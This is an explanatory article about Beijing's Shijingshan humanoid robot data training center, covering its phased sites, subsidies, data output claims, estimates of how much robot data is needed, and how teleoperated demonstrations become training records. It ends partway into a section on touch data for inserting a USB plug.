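# Beijing's Shijingshan robot training center and the business of robot training

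## The July 2026 report and what it describes

At the Humanoid Robot Data Training Center in Beijing's Shijingshan district, people guide humanoid robots through factory, shop and household tasks and record the results, so that developers can train AI models on the recordings. The robots have a head, a trunk and two arms, and are meant to work in places made for people. Sputnik's *Inside Beijing’s Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off*, published on 28 July 2026, describes the center. The article opens with one of the robots slowly picking up a medicine box, turning it and putting it down in a set place. A young trainer with a virtual-reality (VR) headset and hand controllers stands next to the robot and takes it through the same sequence again and again. Across the hall, rows of workstations imitate assembly lines, parcel sorting and household tidying, and each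 robot there has its own trainer.

Sputnik is Russian state media, and the reporting comes from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Most of the facts about the center come from its general manager, Zhu Kai, who has a service to sell. The article is therefore a fair guide to what the center does and plans, but a poor guide to how large the demand is. Zhu promised a platform for selling robot data across borders, and Beijing Youth Daily's *北京石景山人形机器人数据训练中心全面升级* (2026) reported its launch in September. Outside the state press, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI saw scenes like the one with the medicine box on a spring trip to China, where men in VR headsets steered humanoid robots to open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows.

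### A service that businesses buy

Robot companies used to collect and label their own data, test their machines and look after them once they were in use. The article's main claim, attributed to experts whom Global Times interviewed, is that this work is now separating from the robot companies and becoming a producer service. Businesses buy producer services, such as testing or logistics, as inputs to their own production. "Robot data training is a typical producer service," said Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Chen said consumers never see it because it takes place while a company is developing a product, training a model or putting a robot to work.

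The "service sector" in the headline refers to the business of training robots, not to robots working as waiters and carers. The customers are companies that want to put robots on their production lines, developers of AI models, and platforms that trade in data. The sector therefore includes recordings of robots sorting car parts as well as recordings of robots clearing tables. Some robots at the center do practice service work. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) lists elderly care and the smart home among the center's four fields, next to manufacturing and 5G.

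Zhu argues for buying the service because it lets firms share costs. A firm that trains alone has to buy robots, build mock workplaces and pay people to collect data, and it may need each of them only for a while. In Huanqiu's *人形机器人“上学”记* (roughly, "Humanoid robots go to school"), Zhu compared the old arrangement to small workshops producing data of uneven quality, and said that large-scale standardized production gives the whole industry better data for less money. Speaking from the customer's side, Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot firm in Hangzhou, said in Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) that training data for a single application could once cost a company tens of millions of yuan. He was praising a publicly backed base in Hangzhou that offers to supply such data.

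The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, is more cautious. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a survey of China's robot training centers that CAICT produced with a Shanghai humanoid-robot company and a testing laboratory, warns that many centers build the same mock workplaces, that their real output is limited and that no sustainable business model has formed yet. Training services are also far from fully separate from robot companies, and companies still do a good deal of the work in-house. The robot maker AgiBot and the retail group JD.com both run their own collection sites. CAICT says such sites mainly serve their owners' models, though some now release data to others.

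### Learning from demonstrations

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Industrial robots have long repeated fixed movements that engineers programmed in advance, which works as long as every part arrives in the same position. A robot in a kitchen or a mixed warehouse has to handle soft and hard objects, slippery surfaces, changing light and sudden obstacles. Beijing Daily's *北京“数据超级工厂”助机器人理解世界* (2026) gives this variety as the reason programmers cannot code everything beforehand.

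The alternative is to show the robot what to do. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly through a VR headset, hand controllers, an exoskeleton or a second robot arm that the robot copies. While the trainer moves the medicine box, cameras on the robot's head and hands film the action, and sensors record the angles of its joints and the forces on them. Each recording is called a demonstration. It pairs the camera view at each moment with the movement a competent person chose, and a model can learn from these pairs.

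The model being trained is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and generates the robot's movements. The approach borrows from the large language models behind chatbots, which process text as tokens, small units that are often parts of words, and learn to predict the next one. An arm movement can also be represented as a few tokens. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2. According to Understanding AI, Google took a language model that could also handle images and trained it to generate robot actions directly.

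Robots need many demonstrations to learn this way. Liu Rui, an instructor at a training center in Xiong'an, south of Beijing, said in Xinhua's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) that teaching a robot the basic movement of picking something up took more than 1,000 repetitions. Teaching it the full sequence of picking up a piece of trash, standing upright and dropping it in a bin took another week. Zhu told The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

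### Why the data is scarce

The developers of the first chatbots could collect text that billions of people had already put online. CAICT cites a forecast of about 300 trillion tokens of text on the internet. Nobody had kept a comparable record of physical work. A robot model needs images together with joint positions, torques and touch data. Before the recent boom no one had a reason to store these in bulk, so companies have to produce them one demonstration at a time.

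The internet holds roughly a billion hours of video, according to a count Peike Li cites in a blog post, but video lacks some of the information needed to train robots. A film of a person picking up a medicine box shows the hand and the box but not how hard the fingers press, and it contains no commands that a robot's motors could carry out. Developers can recover part of this missing information with extra processing, and many now try to.

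Research datasets for training robots were small a few years ago. Karl Pertsch, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, recalled in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest ones in use around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Pertsch helped organize Open X-Embodiment, which pooled data from many laboratories and reached about 2,000 hours. DROID, another joint dataset, took 50 people a year to collect about 350 hours, according to CAICT. Companies then collected data faster. Physical Intelligence, an American firm, gathered about 10,000 hours in a year for its first large model, according to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*.

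Computing power seems to be the lesser obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the largest models for robot manipulation typically train with about 1% of the computing power used to train the leading models in other fields. This does not prove that a lack of data is holding robots back, since hardware and training methods could also be at fault. Zhu told The Standard that China shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and that fewer than 5% of them can do practical work on a production line, largely because of a lack of good real-world recordings. This explanation is plausible, but Zhu has a commercial interest in it.

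### The estimate of 21,200 robots

How much data would be enough? CAICT cites an estimate that starts from a hypothetical "ChatGPT moment" for robots, the point at which one general model becomes widely useful. It supposes that this takes a model with 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and that such a model needs about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. CAICT's footnote for the token figure leads to a post on Substack, a platform for newsletters. The rest is arithmetic. A robot receives 8 control commands a second, each command counts as 3 tokens, and the robot produces 2 hours of useful data a day on 300 days a year:

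- 1.1 trillion tokens ÷ 3 tokens per step ≈ 367 billion steps
- 367 billion steps ÷ 8 steps per second ≈ 45.8 billion seconds, or 12.7 million hours
- 2 hours × 300 days = 600 hours per robot per year
- 12.7 million hours ÷ 600 hours ≈ 21,200 robots working for one year

CAICT estimates that the world now has between several hundred thousand and a million hours of high-quality real-world data. Even at the upper end, that stock would have to grow almost thirteenfold to reach 12.7 million hours. The Shijingshan center has nearly 270 robots of various kinds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级改造，服贸会全新亮相* (2026), and at 600 hours each a year they would need about 79 years to produce that much. The number of machines needed is not unrealistic in itself, since it is below Zhu's figure for half a year of Chinese shipments. If the data came from teleoperation, though, every hour would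 also need a person at the controls.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. The 55 billion parameters are a guess about a hypothetical model, and by the same method a model half that size would need half the data. CAICT says only that the step from parameters to tokens follows the scaling laws of language models, but the numbers fit the rule of 20 tokens per parameter from a 2022 study nicknamed Chinchilla. That rule is based on text and is meant for dividing a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data, not for estimating how much data makes a robot useful. Developers of language models no longer follow it. In online notes on model training, regantih gives 100 to 200 tokens per parameter as the target for 2025, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

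The estimate also depends on what counts as a token. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots, generates motor actions 120 times a second. At that rate, an hour of work yields fifteen times as many tokens as the estimate assumes, but the robot sees no more objects or rooms. The estimate also counts only the tokens the model predicts, not the camera images it receives. Bandaru, in *Foundation Models for Robotics*, warns that token totals for video mean little without the number of frames and the tokens per image. If, for illustration, every step came with one image worth 100 tokens, the estimate would fall from 12.7 million hours to about 370,000, and that much data might already exist.

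Two hours a day is probably too cautious for a training center. Jim Fan of NVIDIA, quoted in a blog post by the software company Daft, gives a practical figure of about 3 hours per robot per day. In the town of Cixi, 40 robots can generate over 30,000 hours a year, or some 750 hours each, according to Xinhua's *humanoid robot training facility in Cixi, China's Zhejiang* (2026). Another Beijing base, run by the Beijing humanoid robot innovation center, has about 150 robots and a capacity of 180,000 hours, or 1,200 per robot. The Cixi and Beijing figures are capacities, and the Beijing base had delivered just under 30,000 hours to outside customers in its first months. A different assumption about working time would change the number of robots but not the 12.7 million hours.

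Changing one input at a time and keeping the others gives the following results:

| Change to the estimate | Hours of data | Robots for one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 million | 21,200 |
| Model half as large (27.5 billion parameters) | 6.4 million | 10,600 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 64 million | 106,000 |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 127 million | 212,000 |
| 120 steps per second | 0.85 million | 1,400 |
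| One image of 100 tokens added to each step | 0.37 million | 600 |
| 1,200 hours per robot per year | 12.7 million | 10,600 |

Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* makes a similar calculation but gets a different result. It assumes a trillion tokens, 50 samples a second and one token per sample, and arrives at about 40,000 robot-years. Those inputs give 5.6 million hours, which equals 40,000 robot-years only if each robot works fewer than 140 hours a year. The newsletter calls its figure a ballpark estimate, and CAICT's should be treated as one too.

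The comparison with the existing stock also has a weakness, because the 12.7 million hours are from physical robots, while CAICT's category of real-world data also includes recordings of people working without a robot, wearing a head camera or holding a gripper. These recordings account for much of the recent growth. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used over 100,000 hours from such hand-held devices for its model *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. If these hours can substitute for robot hours, the gap is closing much faster than the number of robots in training centers indicates. Otherwise, the relevant stock is well below a million hours, and the shortage is worse than CAICT's comparison implies.

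## How the Shijingshan center is built and run

The Shijingshan center's share of the world's robot data is hard to state, partly because the center is several sites. Three opened between March 2025 and March 2026, each run by a different company and with different robots. Zhu Kai described a five-phase plan in the interview that Sputnik drew on. In its draft AI plan for 2026 to 2030, published in July 2026, the district's science and technology commission still lists joining the three existing sites as a future task. A floor area or robot count in a news report may therefore refer to one site or all of them, and reporters often don't say which.

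### Phase one: wheeled robots in Shougang Park

The first site opened in March 2025 in Shougang Park, on the grounds of a former steelworks. According to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025), it covered about 3,000 square meters and held more than 100 robots. The robots assembled parts in mock workshops, cleaned bathrooms, straightened bed sheets and picked tomatoes on a mock balcony. The district provided the premises, funding and help with "application scenarios", the Chinese industrial policy term for real places and tasks where a company can try out its product. Ruiqing (Beijing) Robotics provided the equipment, staff and operating team. The district called the site a public technology platform, meaning it would sell or supply data to robot and AI companies in general.

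Electronics360's *RealMan launches Humanoid Robotics Data Training Center to deliver high-quality data worldwide* (2025) credits RealMan, a maker of lightweight robot arms, with much the same role. Ruiqing was probably RealMan's operating company for the site. RealMan was already a local firm, and the district had praised its arms in January 2025, so the project also gave it a place to show its products.

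The district described all the robots as humanoid, but RealMan's count of 108 machines included two-armed robots on lifting columns, humanoids on wheels and four-legged robots. China Daily's *Advanced humanoid robot training marches ahead* describes the fleet as 100 wheeled robotic arms, and Zhu calls the machines desktop robots. They could practice handling objects at a bench or a shelf, but few if any could practice walking on two legs.

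The original partner later moved out, and a new group of companies refitted the site around motion capture. It reopened in September 2026. Beijing Daily put its floor area at just over 1,500 square meters. The center now has its own name, the Shijingshan District Embodied Intelligence Training Center, according to Hua Ling (2026), in *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心完成2.0升级 “石景山区具身智能训练中心”揭牌*.

### Phase two: Leju's walking humanoids

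Most press descriptions of the center cover phase two, which opened in September 2025. According to the Beijing government, it occupies 10,000 square meters and has 16 full-scale mock workplaces. The robots are Kuavos, two-legged humanoids that stand 1.66 meters tall and are made by the Shenzhen company Leju Robotics. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) reports 100 robots and nearly 200 trainers.

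Hou says the district government and Leju built the site together, but doesn't separate their contributions as clearly as the district did for phase one. Leju supplies the robots and technical management, and its employee Wang Qiang directs the site. The district probably contributed something similar to what it gave phase one, but that is a guess.

The Shijingshan center is one site in Leju's network. In Hou's *Domestic reboot* (2026), the company reported that it had helped build nine training centers in China and produced nearly 25 million data records a year. Wang put the Shijingshan site's output at more than 8 million, so the site accounts for about a third of the company's total if that total covers all nine centers.

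### Phase three: touch sensors and mixed robots

The third site opened on 27 March 2026. Its leading partners are Beijing Tashan Technology, a touch-sensing company, and Beijing Shijingshan Science and Technology Innovation Co, which appears to belong to the district-owned group behind the cross-border data platform. Tashan runs the site and supplies the engineers. More than 100 robots train there in mock homes, hotels, supermarkets and factories, recording touch as well as images and movement.

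Phase three also has dozens of robot models from several manufacturers, while the earlier phases relied on a few models from a single brand, Dong Jianqiang, who heads Tashan's training platform, told China Daily. A recording made on one robot contains that robot's joint positions, which a robot with longer arms or a different hand cannot simply repeat. "Different robot designs are often trained separately, making skill transfer difficult," Dong said in *Beijing's Shijingshan district kicks off the third phase of its humanoid robot* (Guo and Wang, 2026). With several designs in one place, trainers can record the same task on each and give an AI model examples of how the movement changes between robots.

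Engineers at the center start a project by rebuilding a workplace and choosing a suitable robot. They first test the task in a simulation, which is cheaper than breaking things in a physical setup. Trainers then record the task on physical machines.

Guo and Wang, citing local officials, give the area of "the Shijingshan facility" as more than 10,000 square meters. That was already the figure for phase two alone, so it is not a reliable area for phase three, and adding the two figures would be wrong.

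### Phases four and five

Zhu said the last two phases will support the training of foundation models, general models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The center would then move from producing data to developing models, or at least hosting the developers. China Daily reported a more modest plan for phase four, in which gloves that record a person's hand movements would simplify data collection. The two plans are compatible, since a foundation model needs large amounts of varied data and gloves are a cheap way to get it.

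Tashan plans another project in the same park. It signed an agreement with Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. According to the Shijingshan District government's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026), the two want to build a "kindergarten" where robots explore objects by themselves instead of copying people. The district did not present the kindergarten as one of the five phases.

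### Why a steel district wanted robots

Shougang, one of China's large steelmakers, ended steelmaking in Shijingshan at the end of 2010, leaving behind much land and many large buildings. The district's robot industry plans focus on this land. Its draft action plan for 2024 and 2025, *石景山区人形机器人产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）*, proposed a robot industry base centered on Shougang's Winter Olympics Plaza and the Special Steel Park, with old factory buildings converted for pilot production and possibly assembly. The industrial base inside the plaza has a planned area of nearly 37,000 square meters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Shougang Park's Base Strives to Build a Hub for Development and Innovation* (2025).

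The district had empty buildings to fill, but it chose robot training more specifically because it already had some of the companies the industry needs. It had a cluster of virtual-reality companies, which the draft proposed to use for teleoperation and for building large, standardized datasets. It also had makers of robot arms and hands. The planners wanted suppliers and customers so close together that, in the draft's phrase, going up or down the stairs would mean moving up or down the supply chain.

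In that scheme, a training center produces data, and its shared mock workplaces give robot companies a reason to move to the district. Several months before the first site opened, the draft called for a shared data platform using motion capture and teleoperation. At the renaming of phase one in September 2026, deputy district head Zhang Mingming spoke to Hua in similar terms about turning data into better models and practical uses, and about a community linking AI and hardware companies. The location also helps with publicity. Shijingshan is the permanent host of a national trade fair for services, and in August *Showcase + Scale* (Liu Jiatong, 2026) previewed the center's robots among the exhibits.

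The draft also assigned each area of use to a district department. The civil affairs bureau was to connect robot companies with care homes, the health commission was to do the same for hospitals, and the economy bureau was responsible for factories and logistics. The district's promise of "application scenarios" probably means these introductions in practice, since a local government can get access to a care home more easily than a robot company can.

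The draft subsidy rules that accompanied the plan offered shared platforms, including those for robot data and training, up to 30% of their total investment, capped at 5 million yuan. A platform reaches that cap at an investment of about 16.7 million yuan. Platforms that had also won city funding could get up to 15 million yuan. Under these rules somebody else has to pay for most of a training center, which helps explain why each phase has a company as partner.

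The district's draft targets were more than 50 key companies by the end of 2025 and core industry revenue of more than 1 billion yuan. The final version, described in the Shijingshan District government's *Core Industrial Revenue of Humanoid Robot Industry in Shijingshan Expected to Exceed* (2024), cut the number of companies to 30 and kept the revenue target. It also called for breakthroughs in more than seven key technologies and more than four service platforms. The district had 16 companies in the industry at the time, and the district government counted 17 core companies in *Shijingshan District to Establish Humanoid Robotics Industry Base* (2025).

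By August 2026 the district had attracted more than 40 humanoid-robot companies, according to Beijing Daily. That is well above the target of 30 key companies, but the count came eight months after the deadline and may include companies the planners would not have considered key. Beijing Daily gave no revenue figure to compare with the target of one billion. It is unclear how many of the companies came because of the training center, since the district also offered them subsidies, premises and an investment fund.

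### How much data the center produces

Chinese training centers count their output in data items (*tiao*). An item is one recording, and it has no fixed length. Officials and companies have published several totals for Shijingshan:

- RealMan estimated more than 1 million items a year for phase one.
- The Beijing government gave more than 6 million for phase two in October 2025.
- Wang gave more than 8 million for phase two in April 2026.
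- Beijing Daily gave nearly 20 million for the whole district in August 2026, from nearly 270 robots, and again more than 6 million for phase two.
- CAICT, in its survey of the same month, gave nearly ten million for Shijingshan.

The figures conflict partly because they cover different parts of the project. Wang's 8 million for phase two and RealMan's 1 million for phase one add up to 9 million, so CAICT's figure might describe the center before phase three opened. The 20 million figure includes phase three, but Sing Tao Daily attributed nearly 20 million items to a center of about 10,000 square meters. It seems to have combined the whole district's output with phase two's floor area.

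The early figures must also be projections or capacities rather than a year's measured output, because phase two had been open for only a few weeks when the Beijing government reported that it generated more than 6 million items a year. Beijing Daily used the same number ten months later, after Wang had given a higher one, which suggests that the newspaper was repeating the original estimate.

Even the number of robots is uncertain. Adding RealMan's 108 to the round figures for the other two phases gives at least 308 machines when the phases opened. Beijing Daily gives a lower total of nearly 270, in an article that also reports that phase one was being refitted and had lost its original partner. That total could cover phases two and three alone, since each is reported to have "more than 100" robots. In that case, phase three would have produced most of the nearly 14 million items that do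 not come from phase two. Phase three also generates data by simulation, so the item total may include some simulated items.

### One item every two minutes

Simple arithmetic shows whether the number for phase two is possible. Assume 100 robots, 250 working days a year and a shift of eight hours:

- 6 million items ÷ 100 robots = 60,000 items per robot per year
- 60,000 items ÷ 250 days = 240 items per robot per day
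- 480 minutes ÷ 240 items = one item every 2 minutes

A trainer could keep up this pace if the tasks are short. Hou reports that a record takes from seconds to minutes, depending on difficulty. But the two minutes also have to cover putting the objects back, taking breaks and dealing with faults. Some failed attempts may still count, because Wang's team keeps them so that models can learn from mistakes.

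The recordings must therefore average well under two minutes. At the 600 hours per robot per year in the estimate cited by CAICT, 60,000 items would average roughly 36 seconds each. The average would be about 45 seconds at the 750 hours planned in Cixi and 72 seconds at the 1,200 hours of the other Beijing base. An item of this length could show a robot moving some fruit from a table into a box, but hardly tidying a whole kitchen. At these rates, the 100 robots would produce between 60,000 and 120,000 hours a year, less than 1% of the 12.7 million hours in the estimate cited by CAICT.

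The same method gives quite different results for the other totals:

| Site and date of figure | Robots | Items per year | Items per robot per day | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, September 2025 | 108 | 1 million | 37 | 13 minutes |
| Phase two, October 2025 | 100 | 6 million | 240 | 2 minutes |
| Phase two, April 2026 | 100 | 8 million | 320 | 90 seconds |
| Whole district, August 2026 | 270 | 20 million | 296 | 97 seconds |

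The trainers at phase one may have recorded longer tasks, or their robots may have stood idle for much of the day. The item count is consistent with either explanation. Shorter recordings also inflate the count, since a center that cuts one long task into five pieces reports five times as much output from the same work.

The number of shifts per day is also uncertain. Each robot has one trainer at a time, so nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots could mean two shifts. Over 16 hours, the phase-two pace would fall to one item every four minutes. However, in Hou's second article, Wang also puts the number of instructors at more than 100, which would suit a single shift.

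Zhu gave Liu a much higher figure of more than 1,000 "training interactions" per robot per day, or one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. If each interaction were an item, 100 robots would produce 25 million items a year, more than the total Beijing Daily reported for the district. Zhu was probably counting smaller units, such as single grasps, several of which can occur in one recording.

### Sixteen settings, 600 scenarios and 15,000 exercises

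Descriptions of what the robots practice also vary. The Beijing government counts 16 settings in four fields, while Zhu lists nearly 16 application areas in three fields, more than 600 training scenarios and about 15,000 exercises in "atomic skills". An atomic skill is a basic movement, such as grasping, placing or carrying, that recurs in many tasks. Zhu does not define the other terms, but his numbers may describe the same training at different levels of detail.

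A setting is a physical mock-up, such as a parcel-sorting line or a living room. Trainers can create many scenarios in each setting by changing the task or the objects. According to Hou, they also adjust the lighting, place an obstacle in front of a cup or change the cup's contents. Some of these variations may also count as scenarios. If all 600 scenarios belong to the 16 settings, each setting has about 38 on average.

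Each of the 15,000 exercises is probably a distinct drill, such as grasping a certain type of bottle from a certain shelf, which a trainer repeats many times. They cannot be single repetitions, because 100 robots recording 240 items each per day produce 24,000 items and would finish 15,000 repetitions before the end of one shift. If the drills were spread evenly, each scenario would have 25. A year's output of 6 million items would allow 400 recordings of every drill.

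This reading also fits the Beijing government's report that the robots had mastered more than 20 atomic skills by October 2025. Twenty skills and 15,000 drills would mean about 750 variations of each skill, with different objects, positions and surroundings. If so, the number of drills indicates the variety of the data better than the number of items does, though it does not measure how much the drills differ from one another.

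## How a human demonstration becomes robot training data

Trainers at phase two teach robots to clear a table, among other tasks. The robot opens its gripper, picks up a piece of fruit and puts it in a box, while a trainer next to it makes the same movements. Sputnik describes Zhao Ran, a 22-year-old trainer, doing this task. To produce data that a developer can use, the center's staff have to specify the task, record it many times, and clean, label and check the recordings.

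The center has described parts of this process to reporters but has not published its full procedure. Two public datasets with documented methods help fill the gaps. *Humanoid Everyday* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings from two humanoid models made by the Chinese company Unitree. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 310,000 recordings from six kinds of two-armed robots. Some of the RoboMIND 2.0 researchers work at the Beijing humanoid robot innovation center, which runs the city's other large training base.

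### Specifying the task

The work begins with a customer's order. According to CAICT, research customers usually ask for a certain number of hours of varied data. A company that wants a robot for a particular workplace instead sets a target for the task, such as a success rate, and the data is sufficient once the robot reaches it. An order for the fruit task might specify the fruits, the box, the hand to use and the robot's starting and ending posture.

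The customer's order also determines the recording equipment. CAICT recommends teleoperation for long or precise tasks, and hand-held grippers or head cameras for grasping and placing objects when precision matters less. By that standard, a demonstration of moving fruit hardly requires a robot, but a customer may still pay for robot recordings because they match the arms and grippers of the machine it wants to train.

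Staff then split the task into atomic skills. One list of such basic movements comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which built a vision-language-action model and described it in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). With the categories on that list, the fruit task has three steps:

- reach toward the orange and grasp it
- move the orange into the box and release it
- return the arm to its starting position

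The industry has no standard list of skills. RoboMIND 2.0 has 129, and Leju Robotics' *LET*, a public dataset recorded on the company's Kuavo 4 Pro humanoids, has 117. The Beijing government said the phase-two robots had just over 20. These counts are not comparable, because a longer list can mean more abilities or only the same abilities divided more finely.

### From the trainer's hand to the robot's joints

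A VR system tracks where the trainer's hand is and which way it points, but the robot's motors need an angle for each joint. A calculation called inverse kinematics converts the hand's position and direction into those angles. Zhao and colleagues used an Apple Vision Pro headset, whose cameras follow the operator's wrists and fingers. Their software used inverse kinematics to convert the wrist positions into arm angles, and mapped the finger movements to the robot's fingers separately.

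A simple arm with two joints, moving in a plane, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, and the hand must reach a point 30 cm in front of the shoulder and 30 cm above it. The shoulder angle is the upper arm's angle from the horizontal, and the elbow angle is 0° when the arm is straight.

- Squared distance from shoulder to hand: 30² + 30² = 1,800
- Cosine of the elbow angle: (1,800 − 30² − 30²) ÷ (2 × 30 × 30) = 0, so the elbow bends by 90°
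- Direction from shoulder to hand: 45° above the horizontal
- Shoulder angle: 45° minus half the elbow angle (because both parts of the arm are equally long) = 0°

The upper arm therefore points straight ahead and the forearm straight up. If the trainer's hand moves 3 cm forward, the same formulas give an elbow angle of 84° and a shoulder angle of 0.3°. The software repeats the calculation many times a second, so the robot's arm follows the trainer's.

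An elbow angle of −90° also solves the equation. The upper arm then points up and the forearm points forward, with the hand in the same place. Software usually chooses the solution closest to the arm's current posture so that the arm doesn't flip over mid-task. Sometimes there is no solution. If the trainer's arms are longer than the robot's, the trainer can reach a point 70 cm away that a 60 cm robot arm can't.

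Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a hand in space, but each arm of the Kuavo 4 Pro has seven joints, according to Leju Robotics' *Kuavo Studio*. The extra joint lets the elbow swing outward while the hand stays still, so the arm can reach most hand positions with infinitely many combinations of joint angles. The software can choose one that keeps the elbow clear of the box.

An exoskeleton or a second robot arm can make the calculation unnecessary. If its joints correspond to the robot's, software can copy each angle directly. Hou and colleagues used such a device for two types of industrial arm, a VR headset for another robot, and motion-capture suits for the humanoid Tien Kung. Zhu Kai told Global Times that the Shijingshan center also uses exoskeletons.

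The robot also has to respond quickly. Zhao and colleagues measured a control delay of 500 milliseconds with Unitree's standard program. With that delay, if the trainer's hand moves at 20 cm a second, the robot's hand is 10 cm behind. The trainer has to pause until it catches up, and the pause becomes part of the recording. Zhao and colleagues reduced the delay to 2 milliseconds by running the calculation, the motor control and the recording at the same time, and collecting the data took half as long.

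### Three cameras and one clock

The robot has three cameras. The one on its head covers the table and the box, and the two on its hands show the fruit at close range, including when an arm blocks the head camera's view.

The robot's cameras and body sensors record at different rates. A camera may take 30 pictures a second while a joint sensor takes several hundred readings. Software therefore timestamps each image and reading, divides the recording into regular time steps, and matches each step with the data closest to it in time. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 steps a second and kept the data streams aligned to less than a millisecond.

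If the clocks disagree, the recording pairs pictures with the wrong movements. Suppose the camera's timestamps are 0.2 seconds late. The command to close the gripper is then paired with a picture taken 0.2 seconds earlier. If the gripper was moving at 20 cm a second, it is still 4 cm from the orange in that picture. A model that learns from many such pairs will tend to close the gripper too early.

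### Changing the scene between repetitions

If a trainer recorded the same orange in the same spot a thousand times, a model could succeed by memorizing one arm movement, without using the camera images. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with one of the learning methods they tested, which replayed the demonstrated movements without adapting to changes in the scene.

Staff vary the lighting, objects and obstacles between repetitions. Our China Story's profile of the profession, *Robot Trainer*, reports that trainers repeat a basic action thousands or even tens of thousands of times, from different angles and positions.

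For the fruit task, five positions, four kinds of fruit, three light settings and a table with or without an obstacle make 120 combinations. At phase two's estimated pace of one item every two minutes, a robot needs four hours to go through them once. Published datasets vary widely in how often they repeat a task. *Humanoid Everyday* has 40 recordings of each of its 260 tasks. RoboMIND 2.0 averages about 400 per task, close to the number phase two could record for each of its drills in a year.

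The trainers' style should vary less, because CAICT warns that a model can pick up differences in rhythm and habit between trainers as noise. Trainers also have to move in a way that suits the machine, which is often not how they would do the task with their own hands. A person picking up an orange may roll it into the palm with the little finger, but a two-fingered gripper cannot.

### Cutting, labeling and storing the recordings

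The raw recording starts before the arm moves and ends after it stops. Cleaning removes these idle stretches, along with black, blurred or frozen images. The Qwen team kept moments such as the closing of the gripper, when little moves on screen but the robot's grasp of the fruit succeeds or fails.

Next, annotators cut the recording into steps and describe them. CAICT found that every center has its own rules for this. Some cut by atomic skill, some write a sentence for each stretch of time, and some use formal statements about the scene, such as "the orange is in the box". Hou and colleagues cut their long recordings of mobile robots wherever the robot switches between driving and handling objects, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the descriptions. Under their rule, the fruit task would be a single step because the robot stays at the table.

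Labels in robot datasets usually name only the goal and leave out which arm moves, where it touches the object and from which direction it approaches, as Hu, Huang and colleagues point out in *FineVLA*. XLANG Lab's slide presentation of the same project, also titled *FineVLA* (2026), expands the label "Put the block into the bowl" into an instruction to grasp the purple block from above with the right hand, move forward and place it in the pink bowl. Another recording with the same short label shows a grasp from the side. A model trained with only the short label cannot learn which words describe which grasp, so a user cannot later ask for one or the other.

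Labeling takes many people. Some centers record hundreds or thousands of hours a day, according to CAICT, and turn to crowdsourcing because their own staff cannot keep up. JD.com's site can have nearly 10,000 people labeling at once. Staff also have to remove or mask sensitive material, such as people's faces or a customer's production process, before the data leaves the center.

### What a finished record contains

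Hou and colleagues store each finished recording in a single file. Leju's software converts the robot's logs into Parquet, a table format that common training programs can read. The center has not published a sample record of the fruit task, but the sensors reported there and the fields in the two public datasets suggest roughly these contents:

| Part of the record | Contents for the fruit task |
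|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the orange into the box" |
| Images | Video from the head and both hands, possibly with depth |
| State of the robot | Measured joint angles, gripper opening and forces at each step |
| Commands | Joint angles and gripper opening that the control software requested |
| Trainer's movements | Readings from the headset, controllers or exoskeleton |
| Labels | Start, end and description of each movement |
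| Inspection | Success or failure, and the time of any fault |

The numbers inside such a record might look as follows. They are invented, for an orange 68 mm wide and a recording with 30 steps a second:

| Time | Step | Movement | Commanded opening | Measured opening | Finger force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 | Reach | 80 mm | 80 mm | 0 N |
| 3.0 s | 90 | Close gripper | 65 mm | 74 mm | 0 N |
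| 3.4 s | 102 | Grasp | 60 mm | 68 mm | 4 N |
| 6.0 s | 180 | Move to box | 60 mm | 68 mm | 4 N |
| 8.0 s | 240 | Release | 80 mm | 76 mm | 0 N |

At 3.4 seconds the commanded opening is 60 mm, but the orange stops the fingers at 68 mm. This difference keeps the fingers pressing against the orange. If the record contained only the measured opening, a model would learn to touch the orange with the fingers without squeezing it, and the orange might slip out.

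Video takes up nearly all the storage. Three uncompressed streams of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second produce about 83 megabytes a second, or 2.5 gigabytes in half a minute. This fits CAICT's statement that one robot can produce gigabytes of data in a single run and dozens of robots can add more than a terabyte a day.

Finished records can be very short. The 310,000 recordings in RoboMIND 2.0 total a little over 1,000 hours, or about 12 seconds each, and those in *Humanoid Everyday* average about 10 seconds. If the 6 million items a year reported for phase two were also 12 seconds long, they would total 20,000 hours. That is a third of the 60,000 hours estimated by assuming 600 hours of useful data per robot.

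### What touch adds when a robot inserts a USB plug

Wu Hongxiao, an algorithm engineer at phase three, gave inserting and removing a USB plug as an example of what the site's touch data is for. A robot can box an orange that sits a centimeter off center in its gripper, but it has to line up a USB plug with its socket far more precisely. Guo and Wang report that engineers at the site call this kind of precise contact the "last centimeter".

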